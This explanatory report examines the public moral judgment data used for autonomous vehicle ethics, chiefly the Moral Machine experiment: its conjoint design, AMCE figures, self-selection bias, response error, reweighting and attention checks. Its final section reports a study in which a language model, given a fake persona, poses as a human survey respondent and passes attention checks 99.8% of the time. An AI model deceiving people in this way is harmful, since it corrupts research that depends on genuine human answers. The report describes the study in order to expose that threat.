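# Human moral judgment data for autonomous vehicle ethics: sampling, annotation and consistency

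## What is moral judgment data, and how would a vehicle learn from it?

Moral judgment data are recorded human answers about what a vehicle or driver should do in some situation, or about how good or bad an action was. Researchers collect them through surveys, online games and driving simulators, in large part because of autonomous vehicles (AVs). An AV drives without a human driver in at least some conditions, and it will sometimes face a situation in which every available action puts somebody at risk. A model fitted to human answers could help decide what the AV does then. Researchers could also use the same answers to evaluate an AV, or a language model, that was built some other way.

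Traffic law settles most of what a driver does, but it gives little guidance on how to divide risk between a cyclist and the car's own passenger. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) gave two reasons for asking the public about such cases: no simple principle resolves them, and the people who would buy or walk in front of AVs can refuse to accept them. By the second reason, a solution that satisfied every ethicist would be useless if citizens disliked it enough to stay with ordinary cars. This gives a regulator a reason to find out what the public thinks, but not to suppose that the public is right.

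Experts have tried to write the rules without polling the public. In 2017 the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving put human life above animal life and prohibited distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age. It was less clear about how the number of victims should count. The Moral Machine's creators argue in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* that the commission asked for programming that reduces the number of injuries but forbade offsetting victims against one another, and that an engineer can hardly follow both instructions. They would use public preferences to resolve such conflicts.

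Much of the debate about AV ethics borrows the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot proposed in 1967, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports a Stanford researcher's view that the existing social contract around driving should apply to AVs too, and that this essentially solves the problem. If so, a survey about dilemmas measures opinion on a question we can already answer from drivers' ordinary duties.

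### The Moral Machine

The standard example of moral judgment data comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities opened in June 2016. A visitor sees a drawing of an AV that is about to crash and will kill one group of characters if it stays on course or a different group if it swerves. Each group has one to five members, taken from a cast of 20 that includes a baby in a stroller, an elderly man, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on an outcome. This is a forced choice, with no option for "treat them equally" or "unsure".

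Awad and colleagues varied nine factors. Six concern the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three concern the situation: whether the car has to swerve to save a given group, whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each session has 13 scenarios. Twelve focus on the character factors, two for each, with the three situational factors set at random. The remaining scenario is entirely random.

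An ordinary survey can test one or two preferences of this kind at a time. Combining all nine gives about 26 million possible scenarios, far more than any respondent could answer, so the researchers needed a very large number of people to each judge a small random selection. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people had chosen to visit the site and had made 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each person made roughly 17 decisions on average, or little more than one session.

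There are so many possible scenarios that a visitor will almost never see the same one twice. The dataset, though enormous, therefore contains almost no direct evidence on whether a person would repeat an answer.

### Reading one result

The Moral Machine is a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary many attributes at random and infer the weight of each from people's choices between paired options. Market researchers were the first to use conjoint designs widely. Awad and colleagues cite a statistical method from Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), whose *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* shows how a single survey experiment can estimate the separate effects of many attributes. Because the attributes are randomized, scenarios with the young group in the car's path do not differ systematically in the other randomized factors from scenarios with the elderly group there. A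 gap in how often respondents spare each group therefore reflects age and not something that tends to accompany it.

Researchers usually summarise such data with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the change in the probability that respondents spare a group when one attribute changes, averaged over the distribution of all the others. They compute it by taking the share of choices that favour a group with one value of the attribute, averaged over everything else that varied, and subtracting the share for the other value.

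Awad and colleagues report an AMCE of 0.49 for age. This means that, averaged over all the other attributes, the probability that respondents spared young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability that they spared elderly ones. When a scenario sets the young directly against the elderly, exactly one group is spared, so the two probabilities add up to one. A gap of 0.49 then means that respondents spared the young in about 74.5% of choices and the elderly in 25.5%. Only the preferences for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer were comparably strong.

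Very different populations can produce an AMCE of 0.49, so the figure does not mean that 49% of people favour the young. Perhaps 74.5% of respondents always spare the young and the rest always spare the elderly. Perhaps 49% always spare the young and everyone else chooses at random. Or everyone might lean towards the young but spare the elderly in about a quarter of cases, depending on who else is on the road. A regulator would want to treat these populations quite differently, because the first is split by a firm moral dispute, while about half of the second has no view.

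The phrase "over the distribution of all the others" means that the AMCE is an average over the scenarios the website generated, with their mix of jaywalkers, passengers and group sizes. Nobody designed this mix to match a real street, and a different mix would give a different AMCE if the strength of the age preference depends on those details.

### From an answer to a moving vehicle

In a made-up scenario, a child is crossing against the light in the car's path, and two elderly people are crossing legally in the next lane. A respondent clicks to spare the child. The dataset records a description of both groups and the click, but not the respondent's reasons.

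Next comes a fitted model. A simple one gives each outcome a score:

score = w₁ × (people spared) + w₂ × (young people spared) + w₃ × (law-abiding people spared) + …

It then gives an outcome a higher probability of being chosen the further its score exceeds the other's. Fitting the model means finding the weights w₁, w₂, w₃ that make the recorded clicks as probable as possible. Researchers must also combine many people's judgments into one set of weights, a step called aggregation. They can pool all the clicks before fitting, or fit a model to each person and then combine the models by a vote or by Bayesian statistics.

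The weights can then go into a vehicle's planning software, which lists the manoeuvres still available, predicts whom each would hit, scores the outcomes and chooses the manoeuvre with the best score. Alternatively, researchers can use the data only to test the system. They give it the same scenarios and count how often its choices match those of the human majority, or compare its AMCEs with the human ones.

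Using people's answers to guide a vehicle can change what those answers mean. If 74.5% of choices spare the young, software that always takes the higher-scoring option will, other things being equal, spare the young every time. The software then applies a majority preference as a fixed rule, though no respondent voted for that rule as such.

Some researchers have built parts of this chain with driving software. Behzadan, Minton and Munir (2018) presented *TrolleyMod v1.0*, an open-source simulator that seats the respondent behind the wheel. The car accelerates by itself, the respondent can only swerve left or right, invisible barriers can block any escape, and the program records whom the car hits. They intended these records for training and tuning AVs, and named two ways to get from data to behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from people's choices the reward that would make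 those choices sensible, so that a machine can pursue the same reward. Norm inference looks for the rules that people appear to be following. But connecting the simulator to inverse reinforcement learning was first on their list of future work, so TrolleyMod collects data but does not demonstrate that a vehicle learned anything from them. For this step, later projects often used a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons (sometimes from only a few raters) to score actions.

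Errors enter at different stages. Sampling error arises when the respondents differ from the people who will share the road with AVs, either by chance or because the study attracted a particular kind of person. Measurement error arises when someone misreads an icon or taps the wrong side of the screen. It may have affected the Moral Machine, where visitors could open a written description of the characters. Awad and colleagues found larger effects among those who did, as one would expect if some people who looked only at the pictures mistook who was in them. But those who chose to read may simply have been more careful people.

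A person may also answer the same scenario differently on another day. This could be a slip, or the person may never have had a settled view, and one response is not enough to tell which. Different people can disagree without anyone being mistaken. Their disagreement becomes a problem when the answers are combined, because the vehicle needs one instruction even if a quarter of people disagree with the rest.

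### Why more answers do not always help

Suppose a population has two equal halves. In some scenario, 80% of people in the first half would spare the young and 60% in the second half would, so the true figure is 70%. A survey that draws people at random will centre on that figure. If a survey instead runs on a website that appeals mostly to the first half and gets 90% of its respondents from it, its figure will centre on 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%.

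| Respondents | Random draw | Website |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% ± 9.0 points | 78% ± 8.1 points |
| 10,000 | 70% ± 0.9 points | 78% ± 0.8 points |
| 1,000,000 | 70% ± 0.09 points | 78% ± 0.08 points |

The 95% margins reflect random sampling error and shrink by a factor of ten when the number of respondents grows a hundredfold. The eight-point gap between 70% and 78% is bias, which a larger sample does not reduce. The website's range therefore includes the true value at 100 respondents but is too narrow to include it at a million. The Moral Machine's AMCE for age has a standard error of 0.0008, which measures only random sampling error.

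Random mistakes cancel out in ratings on an open-ended scale, because some are too high and others too low, but they can skew the results when people choose between two options. If all of 100 people want to spare the child and 15 of them tap the wrong side, the recorded share is 85%, because nobody wanted the other option and so no opposite mistakes can offset those 15.

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) show how response errors bias survey results in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. If τ is the chance that a recorded answer is the opposite of what the person prefers, a true share p appears, on average, as p × (1 − 2τ) + τ, and an average marginal component effect (AMCE) shrinks to (1 − 2τ) times its true size. With τ at 0.15, a true 70% appears as 64% and every AMCE shrinks by 30%. Adding ten million respondents with the same error rate would not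 remove this bias.

To estimate τ, they asked people five conjoint questions and then repeated the first. The two answers match if someone records their true preference both times or slips both times, so the probability of a match is (1 − τ)² + τ². In new runs of eight published political science studies, with 3,289 respondents, the answers matched between 73.0% and 80.7% of the time. A match rate of 75% corresponds to a τ of about 0.15. The repeat came only moments after the original question, but none of the 9,472 respondents across all their surveys reported noticing it.

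Those studies covered topics such as political candidates, immigrants, housing and climate agreements, so applying the figure to traffic dilemmas is a guess. If the guess is right, the Moral Machine's 0.49 would correspond to a true AMCE of 0.70, and 85% of choices would favor the young instead of 74.5%. The formula also assumes that slips are unrelated to what people prefer. Slips that favor one side, for example because an elderly figure is harder to recognize than a child, could bias a result in either direction.

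How much this matters depends on how the data are used. If slips are equally common in all scenarios, they shrink every AMCE by the same factor, so a vehicle that chose the option with the highest total AMCE would make the same choices. Slips affect a benchmark more, because a system that exactly matched people's underlying preference of 0.70 would look too extreme compared with the recorded 0.49.

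Comparisons between groups are the most fragile, and Clayton and colleagues point out that correcting for slips can even reverse them. If one country has a true AMCE of 0.60 and its respondents slip 25% of the time, while another has a true AMCE of 0.50 and its respondents slip 5% of the time, the recorded values are 0.30 and 0.45, which puts the countries in the wrong order. Correcting this requires measuring the slip rate in each country, because adding respondents would only make the two wrong estimates more precise.

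### What vehicle operators say they use

Tesla and Waymo, two American companies that run driverless services, are not known to have said publicly that they train or check their vehicles using answers to moral dilemmas.

Tesla comes closest to using the vocabulary of moral dilemmas. In his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, describes a robotaxi service in Austin with no driver or safety monitor on board. He gives the example of a car that must either drive through a puddle or move into the oncoming lane, and calls it a "tiny trolley problem". Tesla handles such choices with a single neural network that turns camera video and other signals directly into steering and acceleration. The company trains it on selected episodes from its customers' cars, a fleet that he estimates could supply 500 years of driving a day.

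Elluswamy had made a stronger claim after a conference keynote whose recording appeared in October 2025 as *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes his post on X, which said that robots trained on human data pick up values "aligned with what humans value". These data are records of driving, so they show what people do at the wheel, including their bad habits. The Moral Machine instead collects stated preferences about what should happen in hypothetical cases. A driver who speeds past a school may well believe that nobody should speed there. Elluswamy also mentions rewards as part of the training but doesn't specify what Tesla rewards.

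Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) claims a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives safety as the reason for every lesson. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building networks that go straight from sensor data to steering, while Waymo says it tried the same tools and found that they were not safe enough. The choice of design affects where moral judgment data could enter the system. A separate planning module can hold an explicit weight for each kind of harm, whereas a single network would have to learn the judgments from training examples or through a reward.

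This is thin evidence about what happens inside the companies. Talks and blog posts do not list everything in a training set, and evidence from two American firms does not show what operators elsewhere do or what regulators asked of them in 2025 and 2026. An operator that trained on Moral Machine data would be going against the advice of the project's creators, who wanted policymakers to read the preferences it collected but wrote in Behavioral Scientist that nobody should hand them to engineers to code into AVs.

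## Whose judgments are in the data?

Awad and colleagues describe the Moral Machine's sample as self-selected, consisting of internet users who chose to visit the website and contribute. They did not draw respondents from a register of citizens, drivers or road users. Any claim based on this sample about what "people" want an AV to do therefore depends on how closely these 2.3 million visitors resemble the people whose wishes ought to count.

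### Who visited

Most of the information about the visitors comes from an optional survey that the team added in October 2016, about four months after the launch. About 586,000 people aged 15 to 75, roughly a quarter of all visitors, gave demographic details. Of these, 27% were women and 2% chose "other". Most were in their 20s or 30s and had gone to college. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), which describes 463,675 users' survey answers, reports that many placed themselves near the middle of the political scale.

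People who skipped the survey may also differ from those who completed it, although Awad and colleagues found effects of similar direction and size in the sessions that ended with a survey and in the full data. The gap at both ends of the age range is harder to dismiss, because the best-known result compares sparing children with sparing the elderly, yet the recorded ages start at 15 and include few older people.

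Awad and colleagues analysed the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and their national samples ranged from 101 people to 448,125. If each person in the smallest sample finished one session, they each judged two scenarios about age, or 202 in total. An AMCE of 0.49 would then have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.12, or ±0.17 if each person's two answers always agreed. An error that large could easily hide a real difference between two countries. With 448,125 respondents the margin is negligible, but the respondents may still not be typical of their country.

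One country supplied about a fifth of all visitors, so the worldwide figures lean towards places where the website was popular. Giving every country the same weight would make Luxembourg count as much as India, and weighting by population would let a few large countries dominate. Awad and colleagues kept the visitors' own proportions, and they describe all three choices as justifiable and open to criticism.

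### What randomization protects

The website randomized the scenarios but had no control over who saw them. Randomization makes the comparisons fair for the people who visited, so the data support the claim that these people gave age more weight than fitness. Extending the claim to anyone else requires a further assumption, just as a well-run drug trial on young men does not show how the drug affects older women.

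The assumption would be harmless if everyone had the same preferences, and Awad and colleagues found some evidence that preferences are similar. They tested whether age, education, gender, income, politics and religion predicted the answers of the 492,921 people in their analysis of individual differences. All six had effects smaller than 0.1 on each of the nine preferences, and none reversed a preference. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, though the preference was stronger among women.

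This is good evidence against the complaint that the Moral Machine recorded only the tastes of young male graduates. It is weaker evidence about traits the survey did not cover, and several of those probably affect whether someone visits a website about driverless cars.

### Does agreement with known cultural differences help?

Awad and colleagues also defend the sample by comparing its results with data that other researchers collected independently. When they grouped the 130 countries by their nine AMCEs, they got Western, Eastern and Southern clusters that broadly match an existing map of the world's cultures. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes most of Latin America. Countries that differ more from the United States in the World Values Survey, a long-running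 international survey of beliefs, also tend to differ more from it in their Moral Machine answers (rank correlation 0.49 across 72 countries).

Random clicking would not produce this pattern, so the answers do carry information about how countries differ. But a bias of the same size in every country would not show up in those differences. Suppose volunteers everywhere spare the young eight percentage points more often than their compatriots would. Every national figure would be eight points too high, but the ranking of countries, the gaps between them and the correlations with other surveys would stay the same. A regulator who wants to know whether most of the public supports a rule needs the national figure itself to be accurate.

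Differences in selection between countries could also create correlations. In a poor country where few people were online in 2016, visitors to a site about driverless cars may have been much more urban and educated than the average resident. In a rich country the gap was presumably smaller. Awad and colleagues found that respondents from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who cross illegally, and suggest that experience of lax rule-following explains this. They may well be right, but part of the pattern could come from who visited the site, and the correlation alone can't separate the two explanations.

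### What reweighting can and cannot fix

The usual remedy for an unbalanced sample is post-stratification, which reweights the answers so that measured groups count in proportion to their share of the population. Suppose that men spare the young 70% of the time and women 80%. A sample of 73% men and 27% women gives

0.73 × 70% + 0.27 × 80% = 72.7%

If the population is half men and half women, each woman's answer should count 50/27 = 1.85 times and each man's 50/73 = 0.68 times. The estimate then rises to 75%.

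Awad and colleagues reweighted the Moral Machine's American respondents to match the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau, on four characteristics. They split people into six age groups, two genders, five income levels and five levels of education, which makes 300 cells. Each cell's weight was its share of the census sample divided by its share of the Moral Machine's American respondents. Twenty cells contained no Moral Machine respondents, so the team dropped them, which left out less than 4% of the census sample.

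After reweighting, the five strongest effects barely changed, and eight of the nine kept their direction and order. The exception was the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, the second smallest effect.

However, I would expect a similar result from a sample with a serious hidden bias. Reweighting changes an estimate only when the groups answer differently, and the analysis of individual differences had already found that these groups answer similarly.

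The method assumes that participants in a cell resemble the people in it who never took part, which the researchers call a strong assumption. They also note that the method would need to be repeated in the other 129 countries.

Interest in technology can bias a website's sample even after the results are weighted by gender. Suppose that a fifth of men and a fifth of women are technology enthusiasts, that enthusiasts spare the young ten percentage points more often than others of their gender, and that only enthusiasts visit the website. The data would then overstate by eight points how often each gender spares the young, and weighting by gender would not correct the error.

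| | Visitors | Whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Men who spare the young | 70% | 62% |
| Women who spare the young | 80% | 72% |
| Average with 73% men | 72.7% | 64.7% |
| Average with 50% men | 75% | 67% |

Reweighting by gender moves the estimate from 72.7% to 75%, further from the true figure of 67%, because the surplus of men had been offsetting part of the error from enthusiasm. With other numbers, the two errors could push the estimate in the same direction, and reweighting would help. Nobody can tell which case applies from the visitors alone.

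Reweighting a sample by a trait requires knowing how common the trait is in the population, as well as measuring it in respondents. The Moral Machine's survey included four questions about attitudes to machine intelligence, which the team left out of its analysis. To reweight by the answers, the team would have needed population figures for those attitudes, but the only characteristics it could find in both the survey and the population data were gender, age, income and education.

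### How little selection it takes

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much a hidden bias of this kind costs. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the difference between a sample's average and the population's average is exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that took part, σ is the standard deviation of the answers, and ρ is the correlation between taking part and the answer. Both σ and ρ are defined over the whole population, including people who never took part. The formula is plain algebra, so it holds however respondents entered the sample. It assumes the recorded answers are accurate, so careless or automated responses are an additional problem.

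Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, and closer the larger the population is. Volunteers offer no such guarantee. Setting the error equal to the typical error of a simple random sample gives the number of random respondents that the volunteers are worth:

effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

If 450,000 people volunteer from a population of 250 million, the sampled fraction f is 0.0018. If ρ is 0.005, the effective sample size is 0.0018 / (0.9982 × 0.000025), or about 72. These values are invented, but they are of the right order of magnitude for a large country's share of the Moral Machine data.

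So few people take part that even a strong tendency to volunteer produces a tiny correlation, so a correlation of 0.005 can seem less important than it is. The table converts it into participation rates, which are easier to interpret, assuming that each person has a fixed preference and that 70% of the population would spare the young.

| Correlation ρ | Visitors per 10,000 people who would spare the young | Visitors per 10,000 people who would spare the elderly | Recorded share sparing the young | Effective sample size |
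|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 71.1% | 1,803 |
| 0.005 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 75.4% | 72 |
| 0.01 | 20.8 | 11.5 | 80.8% | 18 |

In the middle row, people who would spare the young are 31% more likely to visit the site than people who would not. This makes the recorded share who would spare the young 5.4 percentage points too high, which is about 40 times the margin of error (±0.13 points) for a random sample of 450,000 respondents. It also raises the average marginal component effect (AMCE) from 0.40 to 0.51.

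Nobody knows whether anything like this happened to the Moral Machine. Meng points out that ρ can't be estimated from the sample alone, because everyone in it took part. He could estimate the correlation for a survey before the 2016 US presidential election because the votes were later counted, and for support for Donald Trump it was about −0.005. At that value, answers from 2.3 million eligible voters, by coincidence the size of the Moral Machine's sample, give an estimate about as accurate as 400 random ones would. But supporters of a candidate may have had reasons to avoid pollsters, and it is less obvious why a preference for sparing children would draw anyone to a website.

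The same arithmetic suggests that the strongest preferences are the safest results. If the public were evenly split on age, people who favour the young would have had to be almost three times as likely to visit as people who favour the elderly to produce the recorded 74.5%, which is hard to believe. The preference for staying on course over swerving has an AMCE of only 0.06, or 53% against 47%, and a 13% difference in the rate of visiting would be enough to produce it from an evenly split public. Selection could therefore plausibly have changed the size of the strongest preferences and the direction of the weakest.

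The formula also applies to reweighted data. Meng's version for weighted data replaces ρ with the correlation that remains after weighting, and adds a factor that increases the error as the weights become more unequal. In the earlier example of 73% men, this factor is about 1.13, so weighting by gender reduces the error only if it cuts the correlation by more than 11%.

People trust large samples partly because samples that cover nearly the whole population are reliable. According to the blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a sample of 99% of the population has almost no error even if collection is somewhat biased. The Moral Machine reached about 0.03% of the world's population, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it.

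### Samples drawn in other ways

A random sample could measure a country's moral preferences, much as an election measures its political ones. If 1,000 randomly chosen people in a country each judged two of the Moral Machine's age scenarios, their answers would estimate the national AMCE to within about 0.04 to 0.05. Awad and colleagues are right that a nine-factor experiment on representative samples in hundreds of countries would be close to impossible, but checking the three strongest preferences in a handful of countries would take much less work.

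For *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray surveyed 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in the United Kingdom, samples they call quasi-representative. They randomly assigned some respondents to a simplified replication of the Moral Machine's forced choice and others to a version that also let them treat the two groups equally. Given that option, about 80% chose to treat children and elderly people equally.

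In their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues say that these results roughly match theirs on some points, such as the weak preference for inaction, and conflict on others, such as saving children. The conflict is little evidence about the effect of sampling, because both the question and the respondents differed. The reply also presents answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users who could set a slider to the midpoint. Most of the strong preferences remained, including the one for the young. Because these users came from the same self-selected population, their answers help show how the wording of the question matters, but not how sampling does.

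Other researchers have posed the dilemmas to new respondents. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies in the United States and Denmark, six online and one in a laboratory, with more than 12,000 decisions. They were designed to replicate the Moral Machine, but both countries belong to its Western cluster, so the studies cannot test differences between clusters. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* compares public attitudes in the United Kingdom and Japan. Japan belongs to the Eastern cluster, so a random sample there could test whether that cluster's weaker preference for sparing the young holds beyond people who visited the Moral Machine website.

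Two analyses have better-defined samples, but they measure acceptance of AVs rather than judgments about dilemmas. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) uses the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, weighted to represent the country, and notes that such evidence "remains the exception rather than the norm" in research on AV acceptance. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026) covers 18,603 people aged 18 to 69 in 17 countries, almost exactly half of them women. All of them hold a driving licence, however, and a sample like this could be perfectly balanced by age and gender yet still leave out everyone who gets around only on foot or by bus.

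*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human behaviour, reuses data from 492,921 Moral Machine volunteers as its human reference and groups them by country. Its standard instruction tells the model that it is a user of the Moral Machine website. That accurately describes the people in the data, but it also means that a high score does not show that the model simulates a country's residents well.

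### Which population should count?

Awad and colleagues suggest that their visitors resemble the internet-connected, "tech-savvy" people who are interested in driverless cars and likely to adopt them early. If those people are the population of interest, the sample needs no correction. But this defines the population by who turned up, and Awad and colleagues accept that the population would then be only 28% female, which they say is hard to verify.

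Early adopters are likely buyers, so a manufacturer forecasting AV sales should ask them. But their judgments are a poor basis for deciding how a car should treat pedestrians, who never agreed to its rules and can't avoid AVs by not buying one. Passengers in driverless taxis haven't bought the car either.

The same person can also answer differently as a buyer and as a citizen. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that people like others to own AVs that save the most lives but would themselves prefer a car that protects its occupants. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021), participants decided as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Across four experiments, the preferred action depended strongly on the role. People tended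 to protect themselves even when the other option would clearly save more lives, but this tendency weakened as the number of lives at stake grew.

The role in which people answer could reverse a survey's result. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of people answering as passengers want the car to protect its passenger, but only 20% of people answering as pedestrians do. A survey of passengers would show a majority for protecting the passenger, while a survey that gives both roles equal weight would show only 40% in favor. Careful sampling would not settle which survey to run. Most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others, so the researcher has to choose a role for each respondent as well as choosing the respondents.

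The fairest population to survey for a rule about distributing harm seems to be everyone who might be harmed. It is also the hardest to sample. It includes children, who can't meaningfully consent to a survey about their own deaths, as well as visitors and residents who can't vote. Researchers would also have to decide whether someone who cycles through traffic every day should count for more than someone who rarely leaves home. Cities can at least reach some of the people that surveys of drivers miss. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) analyses a survey of more than 1,200 local cyclists and pedestrians that Pittsburgh's transport department ran from March to June 2021. The survey asked about safety and comfort around AVs rather than about dilemmas, but the same recruitment would work for both.

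A survey of citizens makes most sense when the result will inform a law, because citizens can hold the government to account for it. The survey would include people who live hundreds of miles from the nearest AV, which is as reasonable as letting them vote on any other traffic law. How much authority their answers should have is a separate question, and under one philosophical position, the choice of sample matters far more than usual.

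*The Relativistic Car* (Pölzler, 2021) considers a car programmed on the assumption that a society's moral beliefs determine what is right there. To show that such a car ought to hit one person rather than another, one would have to show that most members of the society believe so. A biased sample would then lead to the wrong moral conclusion, whereas for someone who thinks that moral truths hold everywhere, it would only give a wrong picture of public opinion. Pölzler calls the evidence about these beliefs sparse and preliminary, so even a relativist would have little basis yet for programming the car.

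The date of a survey also matters. Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that people's current attitudes are a poor guide to policy because experience with AVs tends to improve their view of them, while news coverage of crashes worsens it. The Moral Machine collected its data from June 2016 to December 2017, when few of its visitors could have ridden in a driverless car. Some of them now live in cities where driverless cars operate every day, and nobody has surveyed them again to see whether their answers have changed.

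## Were the answers careful, sincere and human?

Even a perfectly drawn sample gives poor data if people click without reading, answer as a joke or let a computer program respond for them. If careless respondents click at random, they shrink every AMCE by the same factor, as accidental slips do, and the preferences keep their order. For example, if the true AMCE for age is 0.50 and a fifth of respondents click at random, the recorded figure is 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40, because random clicks average out to an AMCE of zero.

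Someone who answers as a joke, for example by running over the children every time, distorts the results more than someone who clicks at random, because the joke answers all bias them in the same direction. The table shows the effect on a strong preference and on one as weak as the Moral Machine's 0.06 preference for staying on course.

| Behaviour of some respondents | A true 0.50 appears as | A true 0.06 appears as |
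|---|---|---|
| 20% click at random | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 5% always choose against the majority | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 5% always choose with the majority | 0.53 | 0.11 |

If 6% of respondents always chose against the majority, the weak preference would change direction.

Patterned answers can also create a preference that few people hold. Awad and colleagues mention "let the car always go onward" as a simple rule that visitors could adopt. If 6% of visitors followed it and everyone else was indifferent between staying and swerving, the AMCE for staying on course would be 0.06, the value the website recorded. The clicks of visitors who sincerely believed that a car should never pick its victims would look the same as those of visitors who just wanted to finish quickly.

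### A game with almost no screening

The main analysis of the Moral Machine excluded only responses that took longer than 30 minutes. This removed 33,838 of 39.6 million, or fewer than one in a thousand. Awad and colleagues set the limit after collecting the data and call it arbitrary, but report that a longer or shorter one makes no real difference. The rule doesn't exclude fast responses, so it would keep a visitor who clicked through 13 scenarios in 13 seconds. The exclusions they list also don't include failing an attention check, a question that tests whether the respondent is reading.

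The team describes the website as a "serious game". After each session, visitors saw which character they had spared most, which they had sacrificed most, and how their priorities compared with those of other users. They could share this summary with their social network. The summary probably attracted many people who would never fill in a questionnaire, but it also gave them a reason to play again for a funnier or more flattering result. In total, 2.3 million visitors completed 2.86 million sessions, so at least about a fifth of the completed sessions were repeats.

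Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only each visitor's first completed session, before the visitor had seen a summary. All nine effects kept their direction and order, so replaying the game probably didn't produce the main results. The check can't detect people who were joking from the start, or who came because a friend had shared a summary and so already knew what the game measured.

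### Attention checks and the people they remove

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, screened their respondents much more strictly. For their first study they recruited 3,003 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and gave them three checks. In one, respondents had to say what day yesterday was and what they had eaten for breakfast. In another, they had to set slider X to 15, slider Y to a larger number divisible by 10, and slider Z higher than Y. In the last, they had to say whether the questions had been about a self-driving car or a human driver, and whether they had been given an option to treat people equally.

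They excluded the 647 people, about 22%, who failed at least one check. They had registered this rule in advance, so they couldn't choose the exclusions to suit the results. In their second study, they used two of the checks and excluded 157 of 1,004 people, and in the third they used only the question about yesterday and excluded 16 of 1,009. The studies recruited from different places, but such different rates suggest that the exclusion rate depends at least as much on the number and difficulty of the checks as on how careless the respondents are.

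Attentive people sometimes fail attention checks too. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026), the psychologist Justin Sulik expects 5% to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform. But he warns that a momentary lapse doesn't make someone's other answers worthless. Suppose a study excludes anyone who fails at least one of three checks. If 100 of its 1,000 respondents are careless and all fail, and each of the other 900 has a 3% chance of failing each check, about 79 careful people would also be excluded, making up over 40% of the exclusions.

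Excluding people who fail checks can also make a carefully drawn sample less representative. Bigman and Gray's recruits roughly matched the British and American populations by age, gender and ethnicity, but the analysis covered only the 2,352 who passed. If half of a sample has little education and 30% of that half fails, compared with 13% of the other half, the less educated fall from 50% of the sample to about 45% of those who remain. If the two halves differ by ten percentage points on a dilemma, this moves the average by only about half a point. Reweighting by education could correct the shift, unless people who fail the checks think differently from people of the same education who pass.

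A check can also remove different numbers of people from the groups that an experiment compares. After exclusions, Bigman and Gray had 1,129 people who faced a forced choice and 1,223 who could also choose equal treatment. If the two groups started out equal, about 25% of the first group and 18% of the second failed a check. One check asked about the equal-treatment option, and its correct answer depended on the group, which could explain the difference. The difference is too small to overturn their main result, but checking people before assigning them to groups would avoid the problem.

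A respondent who fails a check may still be a person. The Association for Psychological Science describes how the psychologist Leib Litman and his colleagues investigated suspicious accounts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They showed the account holders pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, and 96% gave the Indian name. Video interviews confirmed that these were people. They also tended to answer yes more often than no, perhaps to qualify for more surveys. In a study of moral preferences by country, such respondents would add a bias towards agreement, and some of their answers would be recorded under the wrong country.

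### When a language model takes the survey

Researchers who use attention checks assume that a respondent who reads carefully is a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program to test that assumption. It gave OpenAI's o4-mini language model a randomly drawn age, gender, race, education, income, party and home state. The model kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would fit them. Another part of the program could read survey pages, move the mouse and type with plausible mistakes.

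Westwood ran 20 standard attention checks 300 times each, and the model failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of tasks meant to expose abilities that few people have, such as writing FORTRAN code. To save time, he generated these answers without the part that imitates a person using a web page. The pass rate therefore shows that the model's answers look human but gives little evidence about whether its typing and mouse movements do.

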